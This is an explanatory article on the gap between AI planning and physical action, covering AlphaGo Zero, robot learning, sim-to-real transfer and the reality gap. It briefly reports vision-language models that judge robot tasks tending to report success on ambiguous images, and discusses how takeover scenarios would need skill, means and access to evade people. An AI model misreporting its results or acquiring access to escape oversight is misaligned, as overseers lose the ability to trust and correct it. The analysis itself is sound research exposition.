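# From simulated strategy to physical action: why an AI system that can plan may still be unable to act

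## What is the difference between making a plan and being able to carry it out?

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, introduced it in October 2017. The laboratory's earlier program, AlphaGo, had learned from human games before it defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero studied no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program started with random moves and played against itself for about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

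Robots have been slower to reach this kind of mastery, partly because choosing good actions and carrying them out are separate abilities, and Go tests only the ability to choose them.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind trained the program by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. The system observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment changes, and the system receives a reward, which is a score for how things went. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions, and the loop repeats. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, write the environment's side of this loop as p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ if the system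 takes action a in state s.

A simulator is a computer model of an environment in which an AI system can act, fail and start again. In the notation above, it is a program that returns a next state s′ for any state s and action a, any number of times. For Go, this program is short and exact because the rules fully determine the next board position.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to those from the search and its estimate of the winner is closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the next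 search stronger. After three hours of training, the program focused greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 36 hours, it outplayed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

Five conditions made all this easy in Go: the rules are exact, starting a new game takes no effort, the score is clear, play is fast, and a bad move harms no one. These conditions all hold less well when the task is physical, such as driving a car or carrying a glass of water across a room.

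### The same conditions in a kitchen or on a street

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero "perfect knowledge of the game rules". Its search needs those rules to look many moves ahead and work out exactly what the board will look like after each one. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such knowledge. The roboticist Stein (2018) explains in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* that the robot cannot compute a collision-free path past obstacles whose positions are unknown. Stein shows a simulated robot that treats all unseen space as empty, so it keeps entering offices on the way to its goal and having to come out again.

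The glass of water poses a different problem, because the robot may see everything in the room and still lack the rules for how objects behave. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) notes that cameras cannot detect the friction and contact force on which a secure grip depends. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student who used AI to control robot arms, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). The famous results had all come from settings that researchers could simulate perfectly. Simulators of the time could teach an arm basic physics but missed the details of contact between surfaces, so even screwing on a bottle cap took practice in the real world. Engineers call the difference between a simulated environment and the real one the reality gap.

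Physical training is also harder to reset than simulated training. AlphaGo Zero began each of its 4.9 million training games on an empty board. If a robot breaks a glass, somebody has to sweep the floor and fetch another before the robot can try again. Robotics teams build automatic reset routines, but a person usually stands by in case they fail. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that robots learned less well without resets, and much less well when they also had to work from camera images. A simulator can also run in thousands of copies at once, whereas a company that wants to train a policy on its own plant often has only one.

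Scoring a game of Go takes no judgement, because the program receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Quanta Magazine suggests that a driverless car's goal would be to deliver the passenger promptly to the right place, obey every law, and give human life its proper weight when the situation is dangerous and uncertain. A designer has to turn that goal into a number. Even for the glass, a designer must decide how many spilled drops are acceptable to save ten seconds.

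After a robot acts, somebody has to check whether it succeeded. Robotics teams increasingly use AI models that read images and text for this. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects studies showing that these models tend to report success when the image is ambiguous. A policy trained on their judgments can therefore be rewarded for a task it didn't complete, such as delivering a glass.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about nineteen games every second. If a robot needed thirty seconds to carry a glass across a room and another thirty to set up the next attempt, the same number of attempts would take more than nine years of continuous work. QT-Opt, an earlier system that learned to grasp objects from camera images, needed months of robot time spread across a fleet, according to *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on making such learning more efficient.

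Robots can still learn through physical practice. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes real robots that learned assembly and cable-routing tasks in 25 to 50 minutes with near-perfect success, and a four-legged robot that learned to stand and walk in an hour by building a model of its own experience and practising inside it. These tasks are narrow, though, and the survey attributes much of the efficiency to automated rewards, automated resets and reliable equipment. Engineers first had to provide some of the conditions that are built into Go.

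The physical world also keeps changing while a system decides what to do, whereas a Go board stays the same until someone makes a move. A person holding a glass that starts to slip corrects their grip within about 74 milliseconds. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, took 18.56 seconds per decision in one test where it issued a robot's movement commands itself. Robots can leave the fastest corrections, such as tightening a grip, to low-level controllers that run fifty to a thousand times a second. The slower model still has to detect other changes, such as someone moving the table.

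Learning by trial and error can also cause physical harm. During training, DeepMind added random noise to AlphaGo Zero's choice of moves so that any move might be tried. The worst result was a lost game against a copy of itself. Similar randomness in a robot's motors can wreck the robot, so *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper about a robot for reinforcement learning research, treats safe exploration as a constraint on the design of the machine or the algorithm. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues conclude more generally that a system learning on real equipment has to perform reasonably well and act safely the whole time it is learning.

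On a street, unlike in Go, the damage can reach third parties, such as pedestrians, who are affected by a system they neither run nor agreed to use. A larger engineering budget can provide more robots for practice and better sensors to improve scores, but pedestrians still have not consented to take part in that practice.

### Planning ability and capability to act

Planning ability is skill at finding a sequence of actions that would reach a goal if the system's picture of the world were accurate. In Go that picture is always accurate, so little besides the opponent's moves can make a good plan fail.

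To carry out a plan in the world, a system needs skill, physical means and access. If the action affects other people, it also needs their tolerance. A system can have some of these and lack the rest.

Skill is the ability to perform each step under real conditions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* works through a request to find a red cup and bring it to the dining table. The plan is easy to write and has four steps (locate, grasp, carry, place). Then the user asks for the blue cup instead, and the robot's grasping routine returns success while its wrist camera shows the blue cup still on the shelf. The plan to grasp the cup was sound and the cup had not moved, but the handle had hidden the point where the gripper needed to close. The robot has to look from another side and try a different grasp.

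Means are the things a plan uses up or works through. They include money, helpers and actuators, which are devices such as motors and valves that turn a signal into physical change. AlphaGo relied on a helper when it played Lee Sedol in 2016. Aja Huang of DeepMind sat across the board from Lee and placed the program's stones, so it did not need a robotic arm.

Access is the opportunity to use those means where the plan requires it, such as a password, a key, or a connection to a factory's control system. Owners tend to limit it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that owners often decide whether to give a learning system any access to their equipment based on how well it performs at the start. But a system that learns by doing may need to use the equipment before it performs well enough to be given access. The usual workaround is to train the system first on records of how people or older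 controllers ran the equipment, but those records may contain few of the dangerous situations it most needs to learn about.

Tolerance is other people's willingness to let the activity continue. It differs from access because the owner of a machine cannot grant it on everyone's behalf. A delivery firm might own a robot and have the landlord's permission to use it, but still have to withdraw it after the neighbours see it knock someone over.

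Resources such as money, skill and access can partly substitute for one another. Money can hire skilled people, and an employee who already has the keys provides access. Other people's tolerance is harder to replace, although a system doesn't need it while its actions go unnoticed. So a planner without a body may still be able to act through people it hires, and a robot with an excellent body may be able to do very little if it lacks these other resources.

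*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic published in July 2026, illustrates that the ability to make a plan and the ability to carry it out can exist separately. The researchers connected several language models to robots, most of them simulated. Models of this kind can write plans and working computer programs, but none of those tested ever got a simulated humanoid robot to stand up from a collapsed position. They failed even though, when a model commanded the joints directly, the researchers paused the simulator while it worked out its next move. The pauses were needed because controlling the legged robots in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce fewer than one.

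The opposite case is the walking policy that the same researchers used on a four-legged robot. This policy is a separate neural network, trained in advance to turn a speed and a direction into coordinated leg movements. It can walk but has essentially no ability to plan. It goes forward when told to, and it can't work out that the table with the blue X is behind it. When a language model steered it, the two together could search rooms and follow routes, though the best combination scored only 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks.

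The part of that example about language models is quickly becoming outdated. Within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Williams (2026) calls the result after five iterations astonishingly good in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. But the model's skill was uneven. In tests that the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) described in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), it put blocks in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece only twice. Putting a pen in a pen holder took it four hours and cost $55.

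By November a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. The robotics company XDOF ran each task thirty times, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid of the same make as the one they had failed with in July. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks five times each, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Since the completion rate on XDOF's real robots doubled in two months, poor physical skill may not hold these models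 back for long.

Skill is also the only part of the capability to act that these tests measure. The researchers supplied the robots, paid for the computing and gave the models permission to use both, and no bystander had to tolerate the failures. A better model may well be better at obtaining resources and permission for itself, but a higher score on folding T-shirts is weak evidence of that.

The distinction matters for catastrophic risk because many scenarios in which an AI takes control from humanity start with a brilliant plan but give much less detail about its execution. Anyone who relies on such a scenario has to explain how the AI would get the skill, means and access to carry out the plan, and why the people in its way would not notice or would fail to stop it.

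## Why do strategies learned in simulation fail in the physical world?

A policy trained only in a simulator can come to depend on any detail of that simulator, including details that are wrong, so one wrong number can be enough to make it fail in the physical world.

### A car that brakes too late

Suppose engineers train a simulated car to save time without ever hitting an obstacle. The car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) on a dry road. Its tyres can slow it with a force of at most μmg, where m is the mass of the car, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number for how well the tyres grip the road. To stop, the car has to lose its kinetic energy, ½mv². Braking over a distance d removes μmgd of it. Setting the two equal gives the braking distance, and the mass cancels out:

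d = v² / (2μg)

With a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8, the car needs 14.3 metres to stop. Braking early wastes time, so the policy learns to brake only when the obstacle is 15.3 metres away, leaving a 1-metre margin. The car stops in time on every simulated run.

On a wet road, μ falls by half to 0.4, which doubles the braking distance to 28.7 metres, but the car still starts braking 15.3 metres from the obstacle. It reaches the obstacle at √(v² − 2μg × 15.3) = √(225 − 120), or about 10 metres per second. Detecting the water halfway through braking would not have helped, because the tyres were already using all the available grip.

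### The reality gap and the performance gap

The simulated road differed from the real one, and the policy did worse in reality than in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures these two problems separately. It describes the simulator and the real world as two versions of one partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the robot receives sensor readings instead of the state itself.

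| Symbol | Meaning | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| s | State of the robot and its surroundings | Speed, distance to the obstacle, wetness of the road |
| a | Action | How hard to brake |
| T(s′ \| s, a) | Probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | How much the car slows in the next instant |
| z | Observation | A distance reading |
| O(z \| s) | Probability that the sensors report z in state s | How accurate the distance sensor is |
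| R(s, a) | Reward | 1 for stopping in time, 0 for a collision |
| γ | Discount, from 0 up to but not including 1, which gives later rewards less weight | How much an early stop is worth compared with a later one |
| b | Belief, an estimate of the state from past observations and actions | Where the obstacle probably is |
| π | Policy, which turns the belief into an action | "Brake at 15.3 metres" |

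The reality gap has two main parts, the dynamics gap and the perception gap:

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

The dot stands for every possible outcome, so T_sim(· | s, a) is the simulator's set of probabilities for what happens next. D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. E is an average over the situations that come up in the real world. The dynamics gap is large for the car because full braking slows it by 7.8 metres per second every second on the simulated road but only 3.9 on the wet one. A sensor that reports the obstacle half a metre too far away would widen the perception gap.

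The performance gap belongs to a particular policy. The expected score of a policy in either world is

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(bₜ)) ]

where Σ adds up the discounted rewards over all time steps t, and E now averages over the different ways a run can turn out. The performance gap is the difference between the two scores:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. If one real road in five is wet, the braking policy scores 1 in simulation and 0.8 in reality (ignoring the discount), so its performance gap is 0.2.

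Engineers who move a policy from simulation to reality need this performance gap to be small and J_real to be high. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the aim only as making the gap as small as possible. A car that never brakes would meet that aim, because it crashes in both simulation and reality and so has a performance gap of zero.

### Where simulators differ from the world

Simulators often leave out factors that look minor, such as air resistance, changes in light and sensor delays (Liu and David, *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, 2026). Which omissions matter depends on the task.

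Many of these failures occur when objects touch. Real materials deform under pressure, friction varies with speed, and two surfaces can switch between sticking and slipping. Simulators simplify this behavior to save computing time. MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, lets solid objects overlap slightly because this makes its equations easier to solve. This is harmless for many tasks, but *Physical AI* warns that a simulated part may slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam.

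In the braking example, the simulator has the right equation but the wrong number. Sometimes a simulator lacks a mechanism altogether. *Physical AI* describes robots that open office drawers, whose pulls keep stalling at one site even though the grasp looks correct. The real drawers have a soft-close damper and a catch, which the simulated drawer lacks. No friction setting for the simulated drawer would reproduce the stall in every pull, because a damper's resistance increases with speed.

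Flexible parts cause a related problem because most robot simulators treat objects and robot limbs as perfectly rigid. *PGDG* (2026) tested a two-armed robot on four tasks, with 40 real trials of each. The most common failure was an object slipping unexpectedly. Cardboard compressed and its edges rounded where the robot pressed on it, which reduced the effective friction and changed the direction of the contact forces. The simulated cardboard stayed rigid, so pushes that held it stably in simulation could let it slip in reality, especially during fast movements.

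Few simulators model how batteries weaken under load. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to jump up to a set of monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. The jump drew so much current that the voltage collapsed and the robot browned out. After they added the voltage drop to the simulator and penalised it during training, the real robot did not brown out in any trial. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) models the same effect in a smaller robot, with each joint's peak torque falling by 19% when all 14 joints draw current at once. In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) point out that a turn a racing drone can make early in a flight may be harder later, when the battery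 has drained.

Sensor noise is rarely as regular in reality as in a simulator. Many simulators add random errors of the same typical size to every reading. The errors of a real depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, tend to grow with range, and readings go missing at the edges of objects and on shiny or transparent surfaces. A robot sent to fetch a glass of water may therefore have no depth readings where the glass is.

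Delays matter most when the robot or its surroundings move fast. At 15 metres per second, the car travels an extra 1.5 metres if a distance reading arrives a tenth of a second late. That is more than its whole margin, so it would hit the obstacle at nearly 3 metres per second even on a dry road. The motors and gears in real actuators also take time to respond to a command, whereas in most simulators they respond at once.

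A robot's physical behavior can change after its simulator is finished. As its gears wear, the play between their teeth can grow, so a small command may at first produce no movement. Its joints also become less stiff with wear, and its motors behave differently when hot. A policy that suits a new robot can gradually stop suiting it over the next year.

People are harder to simulate than machinery. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent them as simple agents that follow fixed movement patterns and react to the robot in basic ways. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, for example, a delivery robot can learn that driving straight at people is the quickest way through a crowd. The same strategy can cause collisions with real pedestrians, who may be looking at their phones and not see the robot.

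Results can also differ between simulators. *PhySA* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to move more smoothly in MuJoCo, then ran the policy in a different physics engine with the same robot body and task. The gain in smoothness disappeared. A further test within MuJoCo identified the method of numerical integration as a major cause. This arithmetic, which a simulator uses to break continuous motion into small time steps, has no counterpart in the physical world.

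### When simulated success is not real success

*Physical AI* adds an objective gap, which arises when the simulator's test for success does not match what people want. A simulated robot might receive full reward for pushing a part to the right depth in a fixture, even though the real part would then fall out.

The formula for the performance gap can miss this kind of failure because it uses the same reward R in simulation and in the physical world. If engineers also measure only the depth of the real part, both scores are high and the gap is close to zero, so someone has to check separately whether the part holds.

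A bad measure can mislead researchers as well as training algorithms. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) compared nine simulators of a four-legged robot by how well policies trained in them performed. The first measure gave credit for staying upright, and two simulators whose policies left the robot standing still ranked third and fourth. Singh replaced it with a score for following a commanded speed and direction, which gives almost no credit for standing still.

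### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

The training algorithm favours whatever raises the simulated score, whether the gain comes from real skill or from an error in the simulator. Even if the simulator's errors are random, with some raising a policy's score and others lowering it, they tend not to cancel out, because training favours policies that exploit the errors that raise it.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the result simulation optimization bias:

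E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and ξ for physical properties such as friction. Ĵₙ(θ) is the policy's average score over n sampled versions of the simulator. The first term is the score obtained in training, on average. The second is the best average score a single policy could achieve across all the conditions it might meet. The difference is never negative, so training scores tend to be too high even when the errors in the physical properties are unbiased.

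The braking car illustrates this. Suppose half of all roads are dry (μ = 0.8) and half are wet (μ = 0.4). An engineer measures one road at random and trains a car for it in simulation. A policy's penalty is the distance in metres from the obstacle at which the car starts to brake, ignoring the safety margin, or 100 if the car crashes. In simulation, the penalty is 14.3 if the measured road was dry and 28.7 if it was wet, which averages 21.5. No single policy can achieve that average across both kinds of road. The best one brakes at 28.7 metres everywhere. The policies the engineer trains average 42.9 on real roads, because the ones trained for dry roads crash on wet ones. The simulated average is too low even though the engineer was as likely to measure a wet road as a dry one.

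Training can also exploit errors in the simulated physics. *Physical AI* lists several: objects pass into each other, contacts stick when they should slide, and sudden pushes arise only from rounding and jitter in the calculation. A robot can gain speed or grip from any of these errors in simulation, but not in the physical world.

A robotic fish built at ETH Zurich shows how a reasonable simplification can become a loophole. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, used a fast simulator that calculates the thrust of the tail from its speed at each instant and ignores the swirling wake behind it. The speed of the tail is

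v = A × 2πf

where A is the width of the stroke and f is the number of beats per second, and thrust is proportional to v². A tail that beats twice as often and half as widely therefore produces the same simulated thrust. A real fish swims with wide strokes that shed vortices, but a policy that controlled the simulated motor directly settled on a small, fast flutter. Limiting the speed of the motor did not help, because the policy could reach the same speed with smaller and even faster strokes.

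The researchers had fitted the simulated water forces to measurements of the real fish at 1 to 4 beats per second. More than half of the power in the flutter's motion was above that range, where nobody had compared the simulator with real water. Maloney and colleagues suggest that "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". They never ran the fluttering policy on the real fish, so it is possible that the fish would have swum.

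Singh measured the consequences of exploitation more directly, although without a real robot. The study replaced the equations of an ordinary physics simulator with neural networks that learned to predict a robot's next state from recordings. The recordings contained 200 seconds of walking and no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Singh trained walking policies inside several of these networks and then tested the policies in an ordinary physics simulator. At most 0.2% of the episodes inside the networks ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes of the physics test. They had moved into states six to eight times further from the recorded data than a working policy did.

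The formula for the dynamics gap can miss this danger because it averages over situations that occur in reality. A simulator that closely matches ordinary walking can have a small average gap even if it is badly wrong about the strange postures that a training algorithm will find.

### How small errors grow

Unlike the car in the example, which makes one decision that matters, a walking robot makes about fifty a second, and each action changes the situation the next one has to deal with. Engineers call this a closed loop. If a foot lands a centimetre from where the simulator would have put it, the body tilts a little differently and the policy responds to that tilt. The response may be slightly wrong too, and after a few steps the robot can be in a posture it never practised in simulation.

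A closed loop can also correct errors. A driver who drifts towards the edge of a lane notices and steers back. But errors can grow if the policy has not learned to recover, or if recovery is no longer possible, as on the wet road.

If a simulator is wrong by a small amount ε at every step, the simulated and real runs may have drifted apart by up to about tε after t steps. Adding up these drifts over a task of H steps gives the standard upper limit on the gap between simulated and real total scores, ε + 2ε + … + Hε, or about H²ε/2. A task ten times as long can therefore have a gap a hundred times as large, though many policies do much better than this limit. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the result with the discount γ in place of a fixed number of steps. The effective length of the task is then 1/(1 − γ), so a discount of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.

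Some physical systems are also more sensitive than others. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a limit that includes this:

| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) ]

The symbols ε_rew and ε_dyn are the errors in the simulator's reward and in its prediction of the next state. L_r, L_π and L_f measure how sensitive the reward, the policy and the physics are to small changes in their inputs. The last bracket matters most. If γL_f(1 + L_π) is 0.5, dividing by the bracket doubles the effect of an error in the physics. If it is 0.99, the effect is a hundred times as large, and at 1 or above the formula gives no guarantee. A policy that reacts strongly to small changes can therefore greatly increase the effect of a modest error in the simulator.

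Errors can grow even faster when a policy learns continuous movements only by copying an expert, without practising for itself. Earlier work had shown that in tasks made of separate choices, such as chess moves, copying errors grow at most like a fixed power of the number of steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in continuous movement they can grow exponentially, even in systems where a disturbance would die out if left alone. The proof covers simple, smooth policies. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, did better in the paper's experiments.

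A simulator that predicts the next step accurately can still be far off after many steps, as happened with one of Singh's simulators. It had learned from 6 million simulated steps, and its typical error one step ahead was 0.10, in units of each quantity's normal spread. An older simulator, which produced policies that walked, had a one-step error of 0.12. After both had run on their own predictions for 7.4 seconds, the newer simulator's error had grown to 5.9 and the older one's to only 0.7.

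### Why a perfect simulator is neither achievable nor required

More computing power would remove some but not all of these errors. Turbulent air and water are chaotic, meaning that almost identical starting conditions soon lead to different outcomes. Even with perfect equations, a simulator would need impossibly precise measurements to predict a particular gust. Friction and stiffness change with use and are hard to measure. Greater accuracy also makes each simulated run slower, and reinforcement learning may need millions of runs.

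A policy can work in the physical world even when its simulator models that world badly. If the car starts braking at 30 metres, it stops in time on both the dry road and the wet one. The simulator's friction value is still wrong, but the performance gap is zero if stopping scores 1 and a collision scores 0. Braking this early loses some time on dry roads. Policies that tolerate a range of conditions often give up a little performance, and the usual way to produce them is domain randomization, which trains a policy across many varied versions of the simulator.

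Maloney and colleagues added software that limited the tail to slow, wide strokes like those they had measured, so the policy could no longer learn the flutter. With this limit, a policy trained in the crude simulator worked on the real fish. In an outdoor pool, the fish came within 20 centimetres of its target in 13 of 22 undisturbed runs and in 7 of 8 runs in which the researchers disturbed it. The simulated water had no wake and the simulated motor was far stiffer and faster than the real one, but the simulator only had to be good enough for the movements the policy could make.

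A simulator can even become more accurate and produce worse policies. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) notes that when a system behaves partly at random, a simulator that predicts it better does not necessarily produce a better policy. Singh gave 18 copies of the older simulator extra training on data from the physics test. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion better over short periods, but 13 produced policies that failed. Singh had deliberately concentrated the tests near the point where policies began to fail, so this proportion would not hold for simulators in general.

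Engineers therefore need to recognise a good simulator before they trust a policy from it. In Singh's tests, the best way to do this was to take a policy that already worked on the robot, run it in each simulator, and see whether the simulated robot still walked. A team with a new robot may have no such policy, and would have to find out by testing on the robot itself.

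## How do engineers narrow the gap, and how far has it closed?

Policies trained in simulation can now make real robots walk over rough ground and real drones beat champion pilots. They are much worse at folding cloth, fitting tight parts together and working in unfamiliar homes. Engineers use five main methods to move a policy from simulation to reality, and most projects combine several. The methods differ in how much computing and time on the real robot they need, and in how much they reduce performance.

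### Measuring the robot

System identification fits the simulator's numbers to the real machine. Engineers send the robot a series of known commands and record how it moves. They then send the same commands to the simulator and adjust its physical properties ξ, such as mass and friction, until the two motions match as closely as possible:

ξ̂ = argmin_ξ Σₜ ‖ s_sim,t(ξ) − s_real,t ‖²

Here s_real,t is the robot's recorded state at step t, and s_sim,t(ξ) is the simulator's state at the same step. "Argmin" means the value of ξ that minimizes the total squared difference.

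An engineer can estimate the friction between the braking car's tyres and the road from one hard stop. If the car needs 28.7 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, the braking formula gives a friction coefficient of μ = v²/(2gd) = 0.4, and the engineer can train a policy for that road. The test takes time on the real car and wears its tyres. The result also applies only to the road's condition that day, and a wet road may dry within days.

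Fitting numbers does not help when the simulator lacks a mechanism, such as the damper missing from the simulated drawer. Engineers can then train a neural network to supply what is missing. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a review of 232 works, describes an early success with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In 2019, researchers replaced the simulator's motor equations with a network that had learned how the real motors respond. Policies trained in the corrected simulator worked on the real robot without further training, and could even get it up after a fall. Learning a correction takes more recordings than fitting a friction value, and the correction is unreliable for movements outside those recordings.

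### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization accepts that the simulator is wrong and makes it wrong in many different ways. The engineer chooses a range for each uncertain property. Before each practice run, the program draws new values from those ranges, usually without revealing them to the policy. Training then looks for the policy with the best average score:

max_θ E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} [ J(θ, ξ) ]

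As before, θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and J for its expected score. The program draws the physical properties from the distribution p(ξ).

The same method works for images. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only synthetic pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

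Suppose an engineer wants the car to handle friction as low as 0.3, roughly that of packed snow. The braking distance is then 15² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.81) = 38.2 metres. Because the car cannot detect which kind of road it is on, it has to start braking 38 metres away on every road. If it slows down evenly over that distance, each stop takes 5.1 seconds. If it could detect that the road was dry, it could hold its speed for the first 24 metres and cover the same distance in 3.5 seconds. Robustness therefore adds 1.6 seconds to every stop on a dry road.

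Training may not produce even this caution, because the formula scores a policy by its average penalty. Suppose 60% of the simulated roads have a friction of 0.8, 30% have 0.4 and 10% have 0.3. The penalty is again the distance at which the car starts to brake, or 100 for a crash. Braking at 38.2 metres everywhere gives an average penalty of 38.2. Braking at 28.7 metres gives 0.9 × 28.7 + 0.1 × 100 = 35.8, so training favours this policy even though it crashes on the slipperiest 10% of roads.

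Engineers can make a policy more cautious by raising the penalty for a crash or changing what the training algorithm maximises. One method, EPOpt, scores a policy on the simulators where it does worst. Another trains a second network to push the robot off balance while the policy learns to resist. According to He and Xu, this caution helps when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise it needlessly reduces performance.

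Randomization needs no robot time, but it needs a lot of computing and good judgement about the ranges. A range that is too narrow may exclude the real robot, while one that is too wide makes the policy overly cautious or mediocre. Engineers still choose most ranges by trial and error. Randomization also cannot make up for a badly wrong model. When researchers tried to transfer a policy to a four-legged robot in 2018, randomization alone was not enough. They had to improve the simulated motors first, then randomize whatever was still uncertain.

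### Adapting during operation

The cautious car brakes early because it cannot detect how slippery the road is. A car that could detect this would need to brake early only on slippery roads.

Rapid motor adaptation, introduced in 2021 for a small four-legged robot, trains a policy to do this in two stages. In the first stage, the policy trains in randomized simulators and receives the true physical properties of each one. A neural network compresses these properties into a short list of numbers, and the policy learns to adjust the robot's gait to them. In the second stage, another network learns to estimate the same list from the robot's recent movements and commands. The real robot uses this estimate because it has no access to the true properties. If its feet start to slip, the estimate changes within a fraction of a second and the gait changes with it. Neither network needs further training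 on the robot.

A later policy controlled Digit, a humanoid robot, in a similar way. The policy took its past observations and actions as input. It was trained only in simulation, but Digit walked outdoors using it.

Adaptation works only if the robot's actions reveal the information the policy needs early enough for it to be used. Gentle braking reveals little about friction, because the car's tyres hold on both dry and wet roads. The car would have to brake hard briefly while it was still more than 38 metres away, which would annoy its passengers. The method also needs extra training in simulation that includes the kind of change the robot will meet. For example, a policy trained only on different floors can't be expected to handle a loose wheel.

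### Updating the simulator from real runs

Engineers often measure a robot before they train its policy. The trained policy may then produce movements that nobody measured, as happened with the robotic fish's fluttering tail. To catch this, a team can run the policy on the robot, correct the simulator where its motion differs from the robot's, and train again.

SimOpt, a method from 2019, applies this loop to domain randomization. It shifts the randomization ranges until the simulated runs resemble the real ones, so the engineer does not have to guess them. It needs recordings of how the robot moved but no score for how well it did. BayRn instead adjusts the ranges using only the scores from a few real runs.

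Engineers can also copy a whole scene into a simulator. RialTo scans a real room, adds some human demonstrations, and lets the policy practise in the simulated copy before it returns to the real robot. Across eight object-handling tasks, this improved robustness by over 67 percentage points compared with a policy that only imitated people. The scan captures shapes and appearances, but He and Xu warn that a realistic picture does not correct errors in the physics of contact.

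Each round of updating takes more robot time and more training, and early policies can damage the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues also describe ways to shrink the gap without changing the simulator's physics. A robot can use depth readings, which are often easier to simulate than colour images, or move slowly enough that delays and modelling errors matter less.

### Training on simulated and real data together

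Co-training mixes simulated and real examples while the policy learns. For a policy that imitates demonstrations, the training algorithm can minimise a weighted sum of its errors on the two kinds of data:

L = αL_real + (1 − α)L_sim

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Simulation supplies many varied examples, and the real data makes the policy less likely to rely on details that exist only in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a more selective version for reinforcement learning, which penalises simulated steps that differ strongly from real physics.

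The main burden is collecting the real data, often by having a person guide the robot through each task. Simulation can greatly reduce how much real data is needed. RCAN, a grasping system from 2019, learned to redraw camera images in a plain, simulated style so that real and simulated scenes looked alike. After training without any real grasps, it succeeded in 70% of its attempts on a real robot. After further training on 5,000 real grasps, it succeeded in 91%. QT-Opt, the system that needed months of robot time, had used 580,000 real grasps to reach a comparable level.

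### Is it better to measure or to randomize?

Robot time is limited, so a team has to decide how much of it to spend on measurement. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied this choice in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, using a simulated pendulum driven by a motor. A second simulator stood in for the real machine, and its pendulum's mass and length were hidden from the policy's training. The starting guess was 1.0 for both values, while the true mass was 2.0 and the true length was 1.5.

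They varied the number of measurement runs from 0 to 50 and the width of the randomization from 0 to 50% on either side of the estimate. They trained ten policies for each of the 25 combinations. Scores were negative, and higher was better.

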